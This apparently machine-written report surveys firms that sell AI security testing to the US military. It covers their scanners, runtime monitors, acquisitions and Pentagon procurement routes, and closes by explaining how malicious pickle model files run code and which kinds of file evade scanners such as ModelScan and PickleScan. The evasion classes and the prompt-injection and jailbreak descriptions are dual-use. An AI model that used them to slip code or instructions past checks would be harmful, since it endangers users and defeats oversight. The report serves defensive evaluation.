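# Commercial AI security firms that test military AI

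## The companies, their products and their military customers

Commercial AI security firms sell tools and services that look for weaknesses in AI systems, such as malicious code inside a model file or an input that makes a model misbehave. They sell to businesses, the US Defense Department and some allied militaries. Some work only on AI security and are funded by venture capital. Others are large network-security companies, or contractors that also label training data and build AI for their military customers.

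A 2023 US Air Force contract gives a fair idea of what these firms sell to the military. AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm, chose HiddenLayer, a firm in Austin, Texas, for a $1.25 million contract under a research programme for small businesses. HiddenLayer (2023) announced in October that this was its second award from the programme. *AI contract with U.S. Air Force will secure smart systems* (Daigle, 2023) lists what the firm would install: Model Scanner, a detection product called MLDR (machine learning detection and response), and Security Audit Reporting.

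Model Scanner checks a stored model for malware, vulnerabilities and signs that the model has lost its integrity, according to HiddenLayer's product sheet. MLDR monitors a live model's inputs and outputs in real time and can respond by alerting, isolating, profiling or misleading, according to HiddenLayer's comments to NIST, the US standards institute. It needs no access to the model or its training data, which suits a customer that cannot share either. But because it monitors only inputs and outputs, it cannot find a hidden fault until somebody triggers the fault.

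HiddenLayer promised to apply these tools to specific Air Force scenarios but named no model, unit or aircraft. The announcement came on the day of the award, too early to report results. The following April, HiddenLayer (2024) announced a $1.8 million research contract on detection and response, again through AFWERX. The University at Buffalo (2024) confirmed the work and said four faculty members would take part.

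### What counts as AI red-teaming

Going by their descriptions, neither the scanner nor MLDR attacks a model, so they don't appear to do red-teaming, the industry's favourite term for its work. AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by attacking it as an adversary would, to find failures before a real adversary does.

Official definitions of AI red-teaming are looser. NIST's entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* covers any "structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, and notes that testers often work in a controlled setting and with the developers. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, adds that dedicated teams usually do the work, using adversarial methods. *AI Red Teaming*, from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, treats it as a third-party evaluation and one part of a wider testing programme. A developer that attacks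 its own model therefore meets NIST's definition but not CISA's.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security, using teams to probe classified systems. The paper argues that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in finished models. The older practice questioned a plan from its conception, including whether to build the system at all.

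*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument from a cybersecurity perspective, drawing on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers described planning an engagement, scanning, analysing vulnerabilities or breaking into ordinary software. Military red teams have good reasons not to publish, so the two kinds of testing may overlap more in practice than in these papers.

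Some researchers disagree, arguing that AI differs enough from other software to need its own testing teams and flaw-reporting centres, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest path, whichever component it runs through. This seems right for a military buyer, because an excellent target-recognition model is of little use if an intruder can replace the model's file on the server.

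*What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from Georgetown University's CSET, objects that people now use "red-teaming" for every sort of AI testing, when it is only one phase of testing. In the military market, the term can cover file scanning, automated attack simulation, expert-led red-teaming and runtime monitoring.

File scanning software inspects a stored model before deployment, usually without running it, for malicious code, tampering or unclear origin. HiddenLayer's version also checks the software packages that a model depends on, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). A related tool is the AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and software that make up a system, with their origins. Manifest's *Pioneering artificial intelligence security for defense applications* (2023) announced an AFWERX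 contract for managing such lists, in partnership with Tufts University. A scan can show that a file is free of known malware, but not how the model will behave when given a hostile input.

Automated attack simulation tests how a running model behaves. A program sends the model hostile inputs, records the responses and reports which attacks worked. HiddenLayer advertises "expert" attacks with no lead time. Speed is the main attraction, since a customer can repeat the test whenever the model changes. How closely a program can match a skilled attacker depends on which attacks its makers thought to include.

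In expert-led red-teaming, people carry out the attacks. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) piloted this method on chatbots for military medicine and announced the outcome in January 2025. According to Fox, in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, more than 200 clinical providers and healthcare analysts compared three language models, and the office's partner was Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit rather than a security vendor. MeriTalk reported in *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities* that the participants found over 800 vulnerabilities. Clinicians can recognise a dangerous medical answer that a security engineer would miss. But a buyer cannot tell from the total how often the models failed without knowing the number of attempts.

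Runtime monitoring, which MLDR does, is defence rather than testing. It watches a system already in service, so its evidence comes too late to inform the decision to deploy. It does not always look for attacks. On June 30, 2026, AFWERX awarded ResilienX a contract to monitor the health of models in uncrewed aircraft systems, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Contract Awarded for Model Health Monitoring Explainable Defense AI* (2026). The concern is that a model may encounter sensors, surroundings or missions unlike those in its tests and begin to give unreliable results with no outward sign.

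Some contracts resemble AI red-teaming but use AI to test other systems. Seekr (2026) announced an Army contract under which its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy, will search for vulnerabilities in missile and aviation systems. The Army's Project Griffin aims to build agents that read network sensors and act against intruders on their own. An Army official said in August that the service needed help deploying them securely, since vulnerable agents would give an adversary another target (DefenseScoop, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, 2026). The distinction can blur because agents of this sort would need red-teaming themselves.

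### Language models and perception models

Most of the systems under test are language models or perception models. A language model takes in text and produces text, so an attacker can manipulate it with words alone. One common method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a message or document that the model reads, hoping the model will follow them. A perception model detects or classifies objects from camera, infrared, radar or other sensor data. An attacker can alter the object, the scene or the data, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. Sinha and colleagues observe that image classifiers have become little more robust against them after more than a decade of study.

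Language models have spread across the department, from the medical staff in the CDAO's pilot to people who work on classified systems. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced that it could use technology from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI in classified settings, the Greek newspaper To Vima reported in *ΗΠΑ* (2026). For months before that, Anthropic's Claude had been one of the few models available in those settings, through Palantir, which supplies the military with AI tools on its Maven platform.

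Perception models serve intelligence analysts and the operators of uncrewed vehicles. The clearest case of commercial testing involves the National Air and Space Intelligence Center (NASIC), which analyses foreign air and space threats for the department. CalypsoAI, then a start-up, agreed to extend its testing product, VESPR Validate, to synthetic aperture radar, according to Intelligence Community News' *CalypsoAI starts work with NASIC*. This radar builds images from echoes gathered along a flight path and produces far more data than analysts can look through, so there is interest in models that read the images for them. In a brochure, *VESPR Validate*, CalypsoAI also offered to test models for drone imagery in bad weather, but the brochure doesn't show that any unit accepted.

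An agency uploaded its algorithm and a set of test data and got back a performance report, according to GovConWire's *CalypsoAI's Mitchell Sipus*. Because the agency supplied the data, the report could be no better than the images in that set. Language models are easier to test, because anyone can write a hostile sentence, whereas few outside firms have military radar imagery.

### Who sells the services

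Specialist firms are the first of three groups of sellers. HiddenLayer is still independent and announced a $100 million funding round in September, with the venture arms of Microsoft and Booz Allen among the investors (HiddenLayer, 2026). Manifest and ResilienX are also specialists, and each sells a narrower product.

Large security vendors make up the second group, and they got there by buying specialists:

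- Cisco bought Robust Intelligence. An update to Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024) reports completion on September 24, 2024. Another Cisco page says October, but the dated update is better evidence.
- Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced completion on July 22, 2025, and the technology was to go into its Prisma AIRS platform, which covers scanning, red-teaming and runtime protection, according to Jamison (2025).
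- F5, which sells software and equipment for managing network traffic, bought CalypsoAI. The company announced the $180 million deal on September 11, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025), and F5 (2025) reported completion in a post of September 29.
- Check Point bought Lakera, a Zurich firm. Check Point (2025) announced the agreement on September 16, 2025, and the company has since closed the deal, as reported in *Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation*.

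Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* lists Aim, Prompt Security and Apex as three more specialists that larger security companies had bought.

The third group is data and platform contractors that also test AI. CDO Magazine reported that Scale AI, which labels training data and builds AI products for the department, worked with it on a framework that uses measurements and user feedback to evaluate generative models and identify those ready for military use. Across the wider field, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of the CDAO, said it had purchasing agreements for AI testing and evaluation with 79 vendors in 2022.

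The amount of documented military work varies considerably between companies. The best evidence for CalypsoAI is an entry in Inknowvation's *Secure AI*, a listing of research awards. The entry gives a contract number and a total of about $3.3 million from the Air Force for assessing the robustness of AI models, whether or not the tester can see inside them. CalypsoAI also says on its investor's website that the Department of Homeland Security trusted it, but gives no such details.

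Robust Intelligence (2022) announced in its headline a contract of up to $950 million to eliminate AI risk for the Air Force, but explained further down that it had won the right to compete with other firms for orders under that ceiling. HiddenLayer has a similar place on SHIELD, a Missile Defense Agency contract with a ceiling of $151 billion, and HiddenLayer (2026) named no order under it. The "Awardable" status that HiddenLayer announced in 2026 is weaker still. It lets government customers watch the company's video in an online marketplace, and no one has bought anything at that point.

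| Company | Product | Owner | Defence work | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer | Model Scanner, MLDR, Automated Red Teaming | Independent, venture-backed | Air Force contracts, 2023 and 2024; place on SHIELD, 2026 | Two contracts, one confirmed by a partner; SHIELD is a right to compete |
| Manifest | AI bills of materials | Small business at time of award | Air Force contract, 2023 | Contract, company announcement |
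| ResilienX | Runtime monitoring for uncrewed aircraft | Small business at time of award | Air Force contract, 2026 | Contract, trade press |
| Robust Intelligence | Automated red-teaming, AI Firewall | Cisco, since September 2024 | Place on an Air Force contract, 2022 | Right to compete for orders |
| CalypsoAI | VESPR Validate | F5, since September 2025 | Air Force "Secure AI" research; radar models for the intelligence centre | Contract number for the first; company announcement for the second |
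| Protect AI | Technology now in Prisma AIRS | Palo Alto Networks, since July 2025 | None confirmed | Government is one of the markets the buyer names |
| Lakera | Security for language models and agents | Check Point, agreed September 2025, since completed | None confirmed | None |
| Scale AI | Evaluation framework for generative models | Private company | Work with the Defense Department | Company statement, trade press |

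It is only partly clear whether the defence products survived the sale of the companies. Cisco says Robust Intelligence's technology is at the core of Cisco AI Defense, but that doesn't establish whether Cisco still competes for the Air Force orders. F5 released CalypsoAI's technology as F5 AI Guardrails and F5 AI Red Team. Neither product keeps the VESPR name, and it is not known whether the radar testing continues. An agency that chose CalypsoAI for its work on images now deals with F5, whose main business is network traffic.

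Security vendors are no longer the only companies buying AI security firms. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a start-up that helps large businesses find and fix security flaws in AI models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Two months later OpenAI was one of the seven companies on the Pentagon's list for classified use.

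## How the Defense Department buys these services

The Defense Department buys AI testing and security tools through several routes, and what a company gets from an "award" depends on the route. Some awards pay for a piece of work, while others set an agreed price list or only give the company the right to bid for work later. Agencies have wide latitude in choosing a route, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Defense Department, and read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. It picked the purchases for variety, so the findings may not hold for federal AI buying as a whole.

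HiddenLayer, for example, has taken three of the routes, winning small-business research awards, a place on a very large shared contract and a listing in an online marketplace.

### Small-business research awards

HiddenLayer won its two Air Force contracts through research programmes that only small businesses can enter. A company sends AFWERX a proposal, and if the Air Force likes the proposal, it funds the company to develop or adapt its product. In 2018 the Air Force added an "Open Topic" to these programmes, which widened the range of inventions it funded, according to SemanticGuard, an Alabama cybersecurity firm that also won an award. Under an open topic, companies suggest a military use for something they already make or want to make. They compete on the promise of the idea because there is no detailed specification to meet.

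Phase I of these programmes normally pays for a feasibility study and Phase II for development. HiddenLayer's $1.25 million contract in 2023 was "Direct-to-Phase II", which skips the feasibility study. SemanticGuard's Phase II award was also $1.25 million, though for a different kind of product. The matching sums suggest that AFWERX was paying a standard amount, in which case they are weak evidence of how much the Air Force valued AI security.

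The $1.8 million award in 2024 came from a related programme, Small Business Technology Transfer, which pairs companies with research institutions. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist, led the University at Buffalo's side of the work with three faculty members from its management school, according to the university's *UB partnership receives $1.8 million award to accelerate security for AI adoption* (2024). One of them described the threat as attacks that cause models to misclassify, for instance when they sort images or look for fraud. The project also aimed to bring the technology to private customers sooner, so the Air Force was partly paying to help HiddenLayer grow.

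AFWERX signed 4,697 contracts worth more than $2.6 billion between 2019 and May 2024, an average of about $550,000 each. One of HiddenLayer's awards was more than twice that average, and the other was more than three times. The awards are evidence that Air Force reviewers thought the proposals worth funding, but not that the products worked or that any unit later bought them. A unit that wanted to keep the tools after the research money ran out would need another contract.

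The route is attractive to a young company such as Manifest, which also came in through AFWERX, because it funds the work and gives the company a military customer to cite in later bids.

### The Tradewinds marketplace

The CDAO runs the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, an online library of pitch videos. A company submits a video about its product, and assessors score it. If the video passes, the company becomes "Awardable". Government staff with an account can then buy from the company without holding a new competition, because the department counts the scoring as the competition.

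When HiddenLayer announced its own status in June 2026, it said successful applicants had shown innovation, scalability and potential impact on national security missions. Those criteria are sensible for judging an idea, but a good video can make a weak detection product look as strong as an effective one. A buyer who wants to know how many attacks the product catches still has to run a trial.

### The 2022 testing agreements

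Under a blanket purchase agreement, an agency and a qualified vendor settle terms and prices in advance, and offices then place orders as they need them. GAO classes these arrangements as agreements, not contracts.

In 2022, Army Contracting Command at Rock Island signed 79 testing agreements on behalf of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), 44 with small businesses and 35 with large ones, according to JAIC. Each agreement had a ceiling of $15 million, for a combined maximum of about $1.2 billion.

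This route was the most clearly designed for testing. The centre wanted the vendors to build specialised test tools and planned to use the agreements to set evaluation criteria, performance metrics and standards for automated testing. Any office in the department could place orders under the agreements. The centre also supplied a table of intellectual property options to help offices write their requirements, which was sensible because a buyer that doesn't ask for rights to the test results may not get them.

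JAIC announced its agreements with 79 companies before it could report any orders, and how much the department has ordered since is unconfirmed. The agreements show that many companies were willing to sell AI testing, but without the orders it is unclear which of them the military trusted or whether any attacked a model on its behalf.

### A place on SHIELD

Companies first compete for a place on the Missile Defense Agency's SHIELD contract. The agency then invites those that win a place to compete for individual orders, and pays only for the orders. This suits an agency that doesn't yet know how much it will need or when. SHIELD can run for ten years and is the main contract for Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system for the United States. Its 19 work areas include cybersecurity as well as test and evaluation, according to HigherGov's *Missile Defense Agency (MDA) SHIELD Multiple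 Award IDIQ Contract* (2026), so an order for AI red-teaming would fit. Other parts of the Defense Department can also order through SHIELD.

The first stage was undemanding. Government assessors judged the technical half of a bid only on corporate experience, according to the advisory firm Baker Tilly. They rated it only as acceptable or unacceptable, according to Fedmarket, which offered bidders a proposal template for $1,500. Bidders didn't need a facility clearance, though a winning bidder without one can compete for fewer orders.

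The agency received 2,463 proposals. Washington Technology's *MDA awards 1,014 companies slots on $151B Golden Dome contract vehicle* (2025) reported the first 1,014 awards. Another 1,086 followed on December 18, 2025, and 340 more in January 2026, according to the Pentagon notice reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. That makes 2,440 awards, 23 fewer than the number of proposals. Some winners share a parent company, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Rejected Few Golden Dome Bidders in Making 2,400 Awards* (2026) counted 2,374 separate parents.

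On January 6, HiddenLayer announced that it had won a place, so it was presumably among the 2,100 winners from December. HiddenLayer (2026) attributed its selection to its past performance on federal contracts, which fits the experience test. Its chief executive also said the award reflected the department's recognition that securing AI systems was now "mission-critical". The department may well believe that, but the award is not evidence of it, because the process accepted almost every bidder, across every kind of missile defence work.

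The $151 billion figure is the most that the government expects to spend through all the holders together over the life of the contract. An equal split would come to about $62 million per award, but the agency does not have to divide the work equally, and it committed no money when it made the awards. The figure is notional enough that the bidding instructions used it as a sample value. Bidders that had to submit a plan for using small subcontractors were to base that plan on $151 billion, as if each would win the whole contract.

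The agency had only just begun preparing for orders when HiddenLayer announced its place on SHIELD. The agency reported in its December 18 notice that it was researching the market and drafting requests for proposals. Whether HiddenLayer has won an order since then is unconfirmed; federal spending records are the place to check. It would normally have to compete again to win one, because the agency must generally give every contract holder a fair opportunity to be considered. Washington Technology lists Booz Allen Hamilton, whose venture arm backs HiddenLayer, among the other holders, so the two companies could compete or work together on SHIELD orders.

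### Other transaction agreements

Other transaction agreements are exempt from most federal procurement regulations. Congress allows the Defense Department to use them for research, prototypes and follow-on production. They appeal to companies that rarely sell to the government and worry about slow awards, losing their intellectual property or having to set up special accounting systems. GAO has found that these agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. Standard protections, such as conflict-of-interest rules and clauses that let the government examine a contractor's costs, don't apply automatically, so officials must decide which ones to include.

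The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the department, reaches these agreements through a process it calls a commercial solutions opening. The unit publishes a problem, companies propose solutions, and the unit pays the companies it selects to build prototypes. A successful prototype can lead to a production agreement without another competition.

Scale AI already has a production agreement, with the CDAO. The office signed it in September 2025 with a ceiling of $100 million and raised the ceiling to $500 million in May 2026, according to Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*. Harris is Scale's head of defence and ends her post by inviting military offices to get in touch, so it is partly an advertisement. It is also the most detailed public description of how the agreement works:

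- A military office sends its money to a central contracting authority.
- The office and Scale write a project agreement, at prices that the CDAO has already negotiated.
- The CDAO pays part of the cost of some of the work.
- Scale begins, and no other company has had a chance to bid.

A project can cover anything Scale sells, including labelled training data, the Donovan decision-support system and a platform on which government staff can adjust, test and deploy generative models. An office can therefore order a model evaluation from Scale as easily as it orders data, without comparing Scale with a specialist such as HiddenLayer. Harris reports customers in the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, defence agencies and the secretary's own offices, but doesn't say how much of the work is testing.

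Like SHIELD's $151 billion, the $500 million is a ceiling. The Next Web's *Scale AI wins $500m Pentagon contract* (2026) treats it more like income and estimates that it gives the company two or three years of funding. Scale is paid only as offices place orders, and it has not published the total so far. The total is probably substantial, since Harris writes that demand exceeded the original ceiling, and the head of Scale's public-sector business told Bloomberg that the Pentagon was "pushing the limits" of the first deal. These statements are much better evidence of real use than a place on SHIELD, although both come from Scale.

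The CDAO agreement is one of several large ones. In July 2025, the department signed other transaction agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, according to GAO.

Skipping the competition saves months, and a competition doesn't always attract more than one bidder. In January 2026 the Army awarded Striveworks a $70 million contract for licences to its Chariot software platform. The Army had invited bids online and received one, according to ClearanceJobs. Other firms at least had the chance to bid, which they don't get when the department places an order under Scale's agreement.

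### What Congress now requires

None of these routes requires the department to test its AI against attack. Congress moved toward such a requirement with the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), written by a Navy engineering officer in a personal capacity, describes the act's main provisions for military programme managers.

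Section 1512 gives the department 180 days to write a policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI. The policy must cover security over a system's whole life and staff training, and it must address a list of threats:

- model serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in the file that stores a model
- model tampering
- data leakage
- adversarial prompt injection
- model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model, typically by sending it many queries
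- model jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions
- supply chain attacks

Much of the law's list, as Courtney gives it, matches what the commercial firms sell. Model scanners look for serialization attacks and tampering, AI bills of materials help with supply chains, and automated red-teaming tools try jailbreaks and prompt injection. But the list doesn't mention adversarial examples, the main concern with perception models, which is a notable gap for a military buyer. The department can still include them in its policy, but the law wouldn't require it to.

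Section 1513 requires the department to create a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI, with stricter standards for higher risks. The framework must build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which defence contractors already have to meet. This section could matter more to security vendors than section 1512, because thousands of contractors could become customers if they need to show that their models are secure. As Courtney describes them, neither section requires the department to hire commercial red teams, so its own staff could do the work.

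The 180-day deadline passed on June 16, 2026. Courtney's paper came out in April, before the deadline, and it is unconfirmed whether the department met it. Section 1533 also set a June 2026 deadline for a team that will develop a department-wide way to assess AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements.

The department's leadership has been pushing for speed. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the CDAO to have the latest models ready for military use within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a main criterion in choosing vendors. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also ordered a board to meet monthly, with the power to waive requirements that don't come from statute. The board could therefore waive a testing rule that rests only on department policy. The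 30-day target favours automated testing over expert red-teaming, which takes longer.

### Whether anyone tests the testers

A buyer could check a red team's skill fairly directly by hiding known faults in a model, including a backdoor, giving each bidder the same access and number of days, and counting the faults each one found. The public descriptions of these routes don't include a test like this before an award.

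| Route | Who can take part | What companies compete on | What an award brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business research | Small businesses, sometimes with a university | A written proposal | Payment for research or a trial |
| Tradewinds | Companies that submit a video | A scored pitch | A listing that buyers can act on |
| 2022 testing agreements | 79 vendors | Qualifications, terms and prices | The chance of orders, up to $15 million each |
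| SHIELD | 2,440 awardees | Corporate experience, then each order | The right to bid for orders |
| Commercial solutions opening | Companies with a relevant product | A pitch, then a prototype | Payment for a prototype, possibly production |
| Scale AI's CDAO agreement | Scale AI | Nothing further at the order stage | Payment for each project |

A commercial solutions opening comes closest to showing the buyer how skilled a vendor is, because the buyer sees a prototype at work before committing to production. Even then, the buyer can judge that skill only if the trial includes faults that the buyer knows about and the vendor doesn't. Otherwise, a short list of findings could mean either that the model is secure or that the red team missed faults.

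Guidance from the White House budget office in April 2025 encourages agencies to test AI products before they award a contract, and recommends using data that the vendor can't see. Project Maven, which uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, gave small contracts to several vendors and tried out their products before it committed to larger purchases, its officials told GAO. A military office could try out red teams the same way, at little cost compared with a $15 million agreement.

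Experts who can design tests for AI are scarce. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed reported limited access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers. Officials at NIST added that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't yet exist because the systems vary so much. The military services don't share a standard either. According to Courtney, each service decides for itself which statistical methods, sample sizes and attack scenarios count as sufficient evidence, and none has to accept another's results. A vendor that satisfies the Air Force may therefore have to satisfy the Navy separately. Courtney recommends making attacks on AI systems a regular part of operational testing, which would at least give the services more opportunities to compare red teams.

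Vague contracts make the problem worse. Maven began without well-defined requirements because the department wanted new capabilities quickly, and its officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They have since been adding performance measures. The same could easily happen with red-teaming. If a contract asks for "an assessment" but doesn't specify which attacks to try, what access to allow and which records to hand over, a vendor can fulfill it by running automated prompts for an afternoon.

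An agency that buys AI through an existing contract may be unable to require more testing later. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they used one to save time when buying an AI planning tool, then found that its terms didn't let them require further testing after the award. Military offices that order through a shared contract could face the same limit unless someone negotiated the testing terms at the start.

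A vendor's skill also matters more in these purchases than in an ordinary software licence. Officials who manage some of the most advanced systems in GAO's sample said that the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. Expert red-teaming is almost entirely a service, so two firms can use the same attack software and get very different results, depending on who runs it and how well they understand the mission.

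A good record of past work could partly make up for the lack of a test, but the department doesn't keep one systematically. As of September 2025, its policies did not require officials to write down what they had learned from buying AI, and officials told GAO that they had to work out on their own how to buy it. An office that got a poor report from a red team had no duty to warn other offices. In April 2026, GAO recommended that the department require officials to collect these lessons, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to a shared government repository. The department agreed.

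## Scanning model files for malicious code and origin

Model scanners are useful because some model files contain instructions as well as numbers, and a computer runs those instructions as it opens the file. Serialization attacks, which are on Congress's threat list, work this way.

### Why opening a model file can run code

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. To store or share the model, a developer converts it into a file, which is called serialization. Python, the main language of machine learning, includes a serialization tool called pickle. A pickle file is a small program. When someone loads it, an interpreter inside Python follows its instructions one by one to rebuild the model.

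Most of the instructions do harmless things, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. Others import a function from the user's computer and call it with inputs from the file. Developers need these instructions to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to run operating-system commands with the privileges of whoever opened the file.

On March 27, 2026, someone uploaded such a file to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, disguised as a version of the language model Qwen2. The file was only 10.2 kilobytes, though the model's weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes. Its single function call opened a connection that let a remote attacker type commands on the victim's machine. According to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), the site's scanners missed the file, and it had 108 downloads in three days.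 Ali and Case reported it, and Hugging Face removed it within two days.

Hugging Face released safetensors, a safer format for model files, in 2022. A safetensors file holds weights but no instructions to call functions, so an attacker can't use such instructions to run code when someone opens the file. The code that uses the weights comes from elsewhere, usually a software library, which the user still has to trust.

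Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reported that monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models had grown from 500 million to 2.1 billion in two years. The format may now be becoming less common among new models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in only 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. But that sample leaves out older models that people still download, and its publishers include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

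PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now has a restricted loader that blocks any function outside a short approved list. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious files but also 95 of 252 harmless ones. None of the 63 harmless models from YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, would load. This is a problem for military buyers because finding objects in imagery is one of their main uses for AI. Some libraries turn off the restriction so that their models will load, which leaves users dependent on a scanner.

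### One file's path through a scanner

Qin and colleagues used their own scanner, DITTO, to trace a malicious Hugging Face file named "pytorch_model.bin". This example illustrates what a scanner has to do, though products differ in detail.

The scanner first identifies the file's format. Several formats use the ".bin" extension, so the scanner also reads the file's opening bytes. It may have to unpack an archive to reach the pickle instructions inside. Quick checks are also useful at this stage. Comparing the fake Qwen2 file's size with that of a real Qwen2 model would have exposed the fake immediately.

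Next, the scanner reads the instructions without executing them. It tracks what the Python interpreter would be holding at each step, and it records each function the file would call, along with the inputs, instead of calling it. Only two of the 258 steps in this file's trace mattered. One imported "eval", a Python function that runs text as code, and the other called it on text the attacker had written.

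The scanner then checks the functions against a denylist, an allowlist or both. ModelScan, a free tool from Protect AI, relies on a denylist, which names forbidden functions and lets everything else through. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, relies on an allowlist, so it flags any function that hasn't been approved. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two. All three tools detect "eval", which is an easy case.

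A scanner can also compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one byte. It can compare this hash with the hashes of known malware and with the hash the publisher lists. If the publisher signed the file, the scanner can check the signature.

The results can go into an AI bill of materials. HiddenLayer advertises a platform that generates one automatically and tracks changes to the model from training through fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. Software can only record what is in the model file and its documentation, so it will miss any dataset that the developer left out.

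Finally, the scanner gives a verdict, which for this file is "likely malicious". It also needs to report clearly when it couldn't read a file, which some scanners do badly.

### How accurate the scanners are

Outside researchers have mostly measured free scanners. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) comes closest to testing commercial ones. It examined the scanners built into Hugging Face, including those from Protect AI and the software company JFrog, and reported missed threats and false alarms. For unsupported formats, JFrog's scanner returned "not a model" and Protect AI's returned "No issue", which a user could easily take for a pass. HiddenLayer's product brief gives no detection or false-alarm rate for its Model Scanner.

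The free tools have had more scrutiny. Kellas and colleagues assembled 336 files, and Ali and Case later ran four scanners on the same set. Qin and colleagues built a larger set, PickleBench, which includes nearly all of those files. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at eBay, used synthetic files. After grouping renamed copies together, the team had 135 files with a known right answer. The other three teams were each also presenting a tool of their own.

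| Test set | Scanner | Malicious files detected | Harmless files flagged | Files without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 files | ModelScan | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 | Not counted separately |
| 336 files | PickleScan | 79 of 84 | 16 of 252 | Not counted separately |
| 336 files | ModelAudit | 82 of 84 | 91 of 252 | Not counted separately |
| 336 files | Fickling | 2 of 84 | 252 of 252 | Not counted separately |
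| PickleBench | ModelScan | 91.6% of those scanned | 4.9% of those scanned | 218 of 1,051 |
| PickleBench | PickleScan | 100% of those scanned | 28.7% of those scanned | 18 of 1,051 |
| PickleBench | Fickling | 98.8% of those scanned | 99.5% of those scanned | 12 of 1,051 |
| eBay set | ModelScan | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 | 68 of 135 |
| eBay set | ModelAudit | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 | 0 of 135 |
| eBay set | Fickling | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 | 25 of 135 |

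Fickling detected 2 of 84 malicious files in one test and almost all of them in another that used mostly the same files. The researchers may have used different versions of Fickling or treated crashes differently. Whatever the reason, a single published score isn't enough for a buyer to rely on. PickleScan's false-alarm rate also rose from 6% to 29% between the two test sets, probably because PickleBench has many harmless files that Hugging Face had failed to scan or had wrongly labelled unsafe.

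ModelScan's good score on the eBay files can mislead. Every verdict it gave was correct, but it gave none for about half the files, including 48 of the 70 malicious ones. An office that treated a missing verdict as a pass would have let those 48 through. ModelAudit gave a verdict on every file and caught all the malicious ones, but it also flagged nearly all the harmless ones. Lan and colleagues point out that those harmless files used custom code that could reasonably be flagged under a cautious policy.

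Scanners do worse on malicious files that turn up in practice. Ali and Case checked 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in the spring of 2026 and found that 41 were malicious, all on Hugging Face. They identified two of the 41 as real-world malware. ModelScan detected 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. These figures leave out any malicious file that the researchers' own tool missed, so the true rates are uncertain, but ModelScan's drop from 89% on the collected files is large.

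The misses fall into a few classes:

- The file uses a harmful function that isn't on the denylist. This accounted for five of the nine files that ModelScan missed in the tests by Kellas and colleagues.
- The file loads a second, hidden payload only when it runs. Three of the nine did this.
- The scanner doesn't open the packaging around the instructions, or stops reading too soon. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all failed to read seven such examples in the tests by Qin and colleagues.
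- An early instruction changes the meaning of a later one. ModelScan read two files of this sort and passed both.
- The scanner crashes or hangs. ModelAudit hung on three of the 41 files from Hugging Face.

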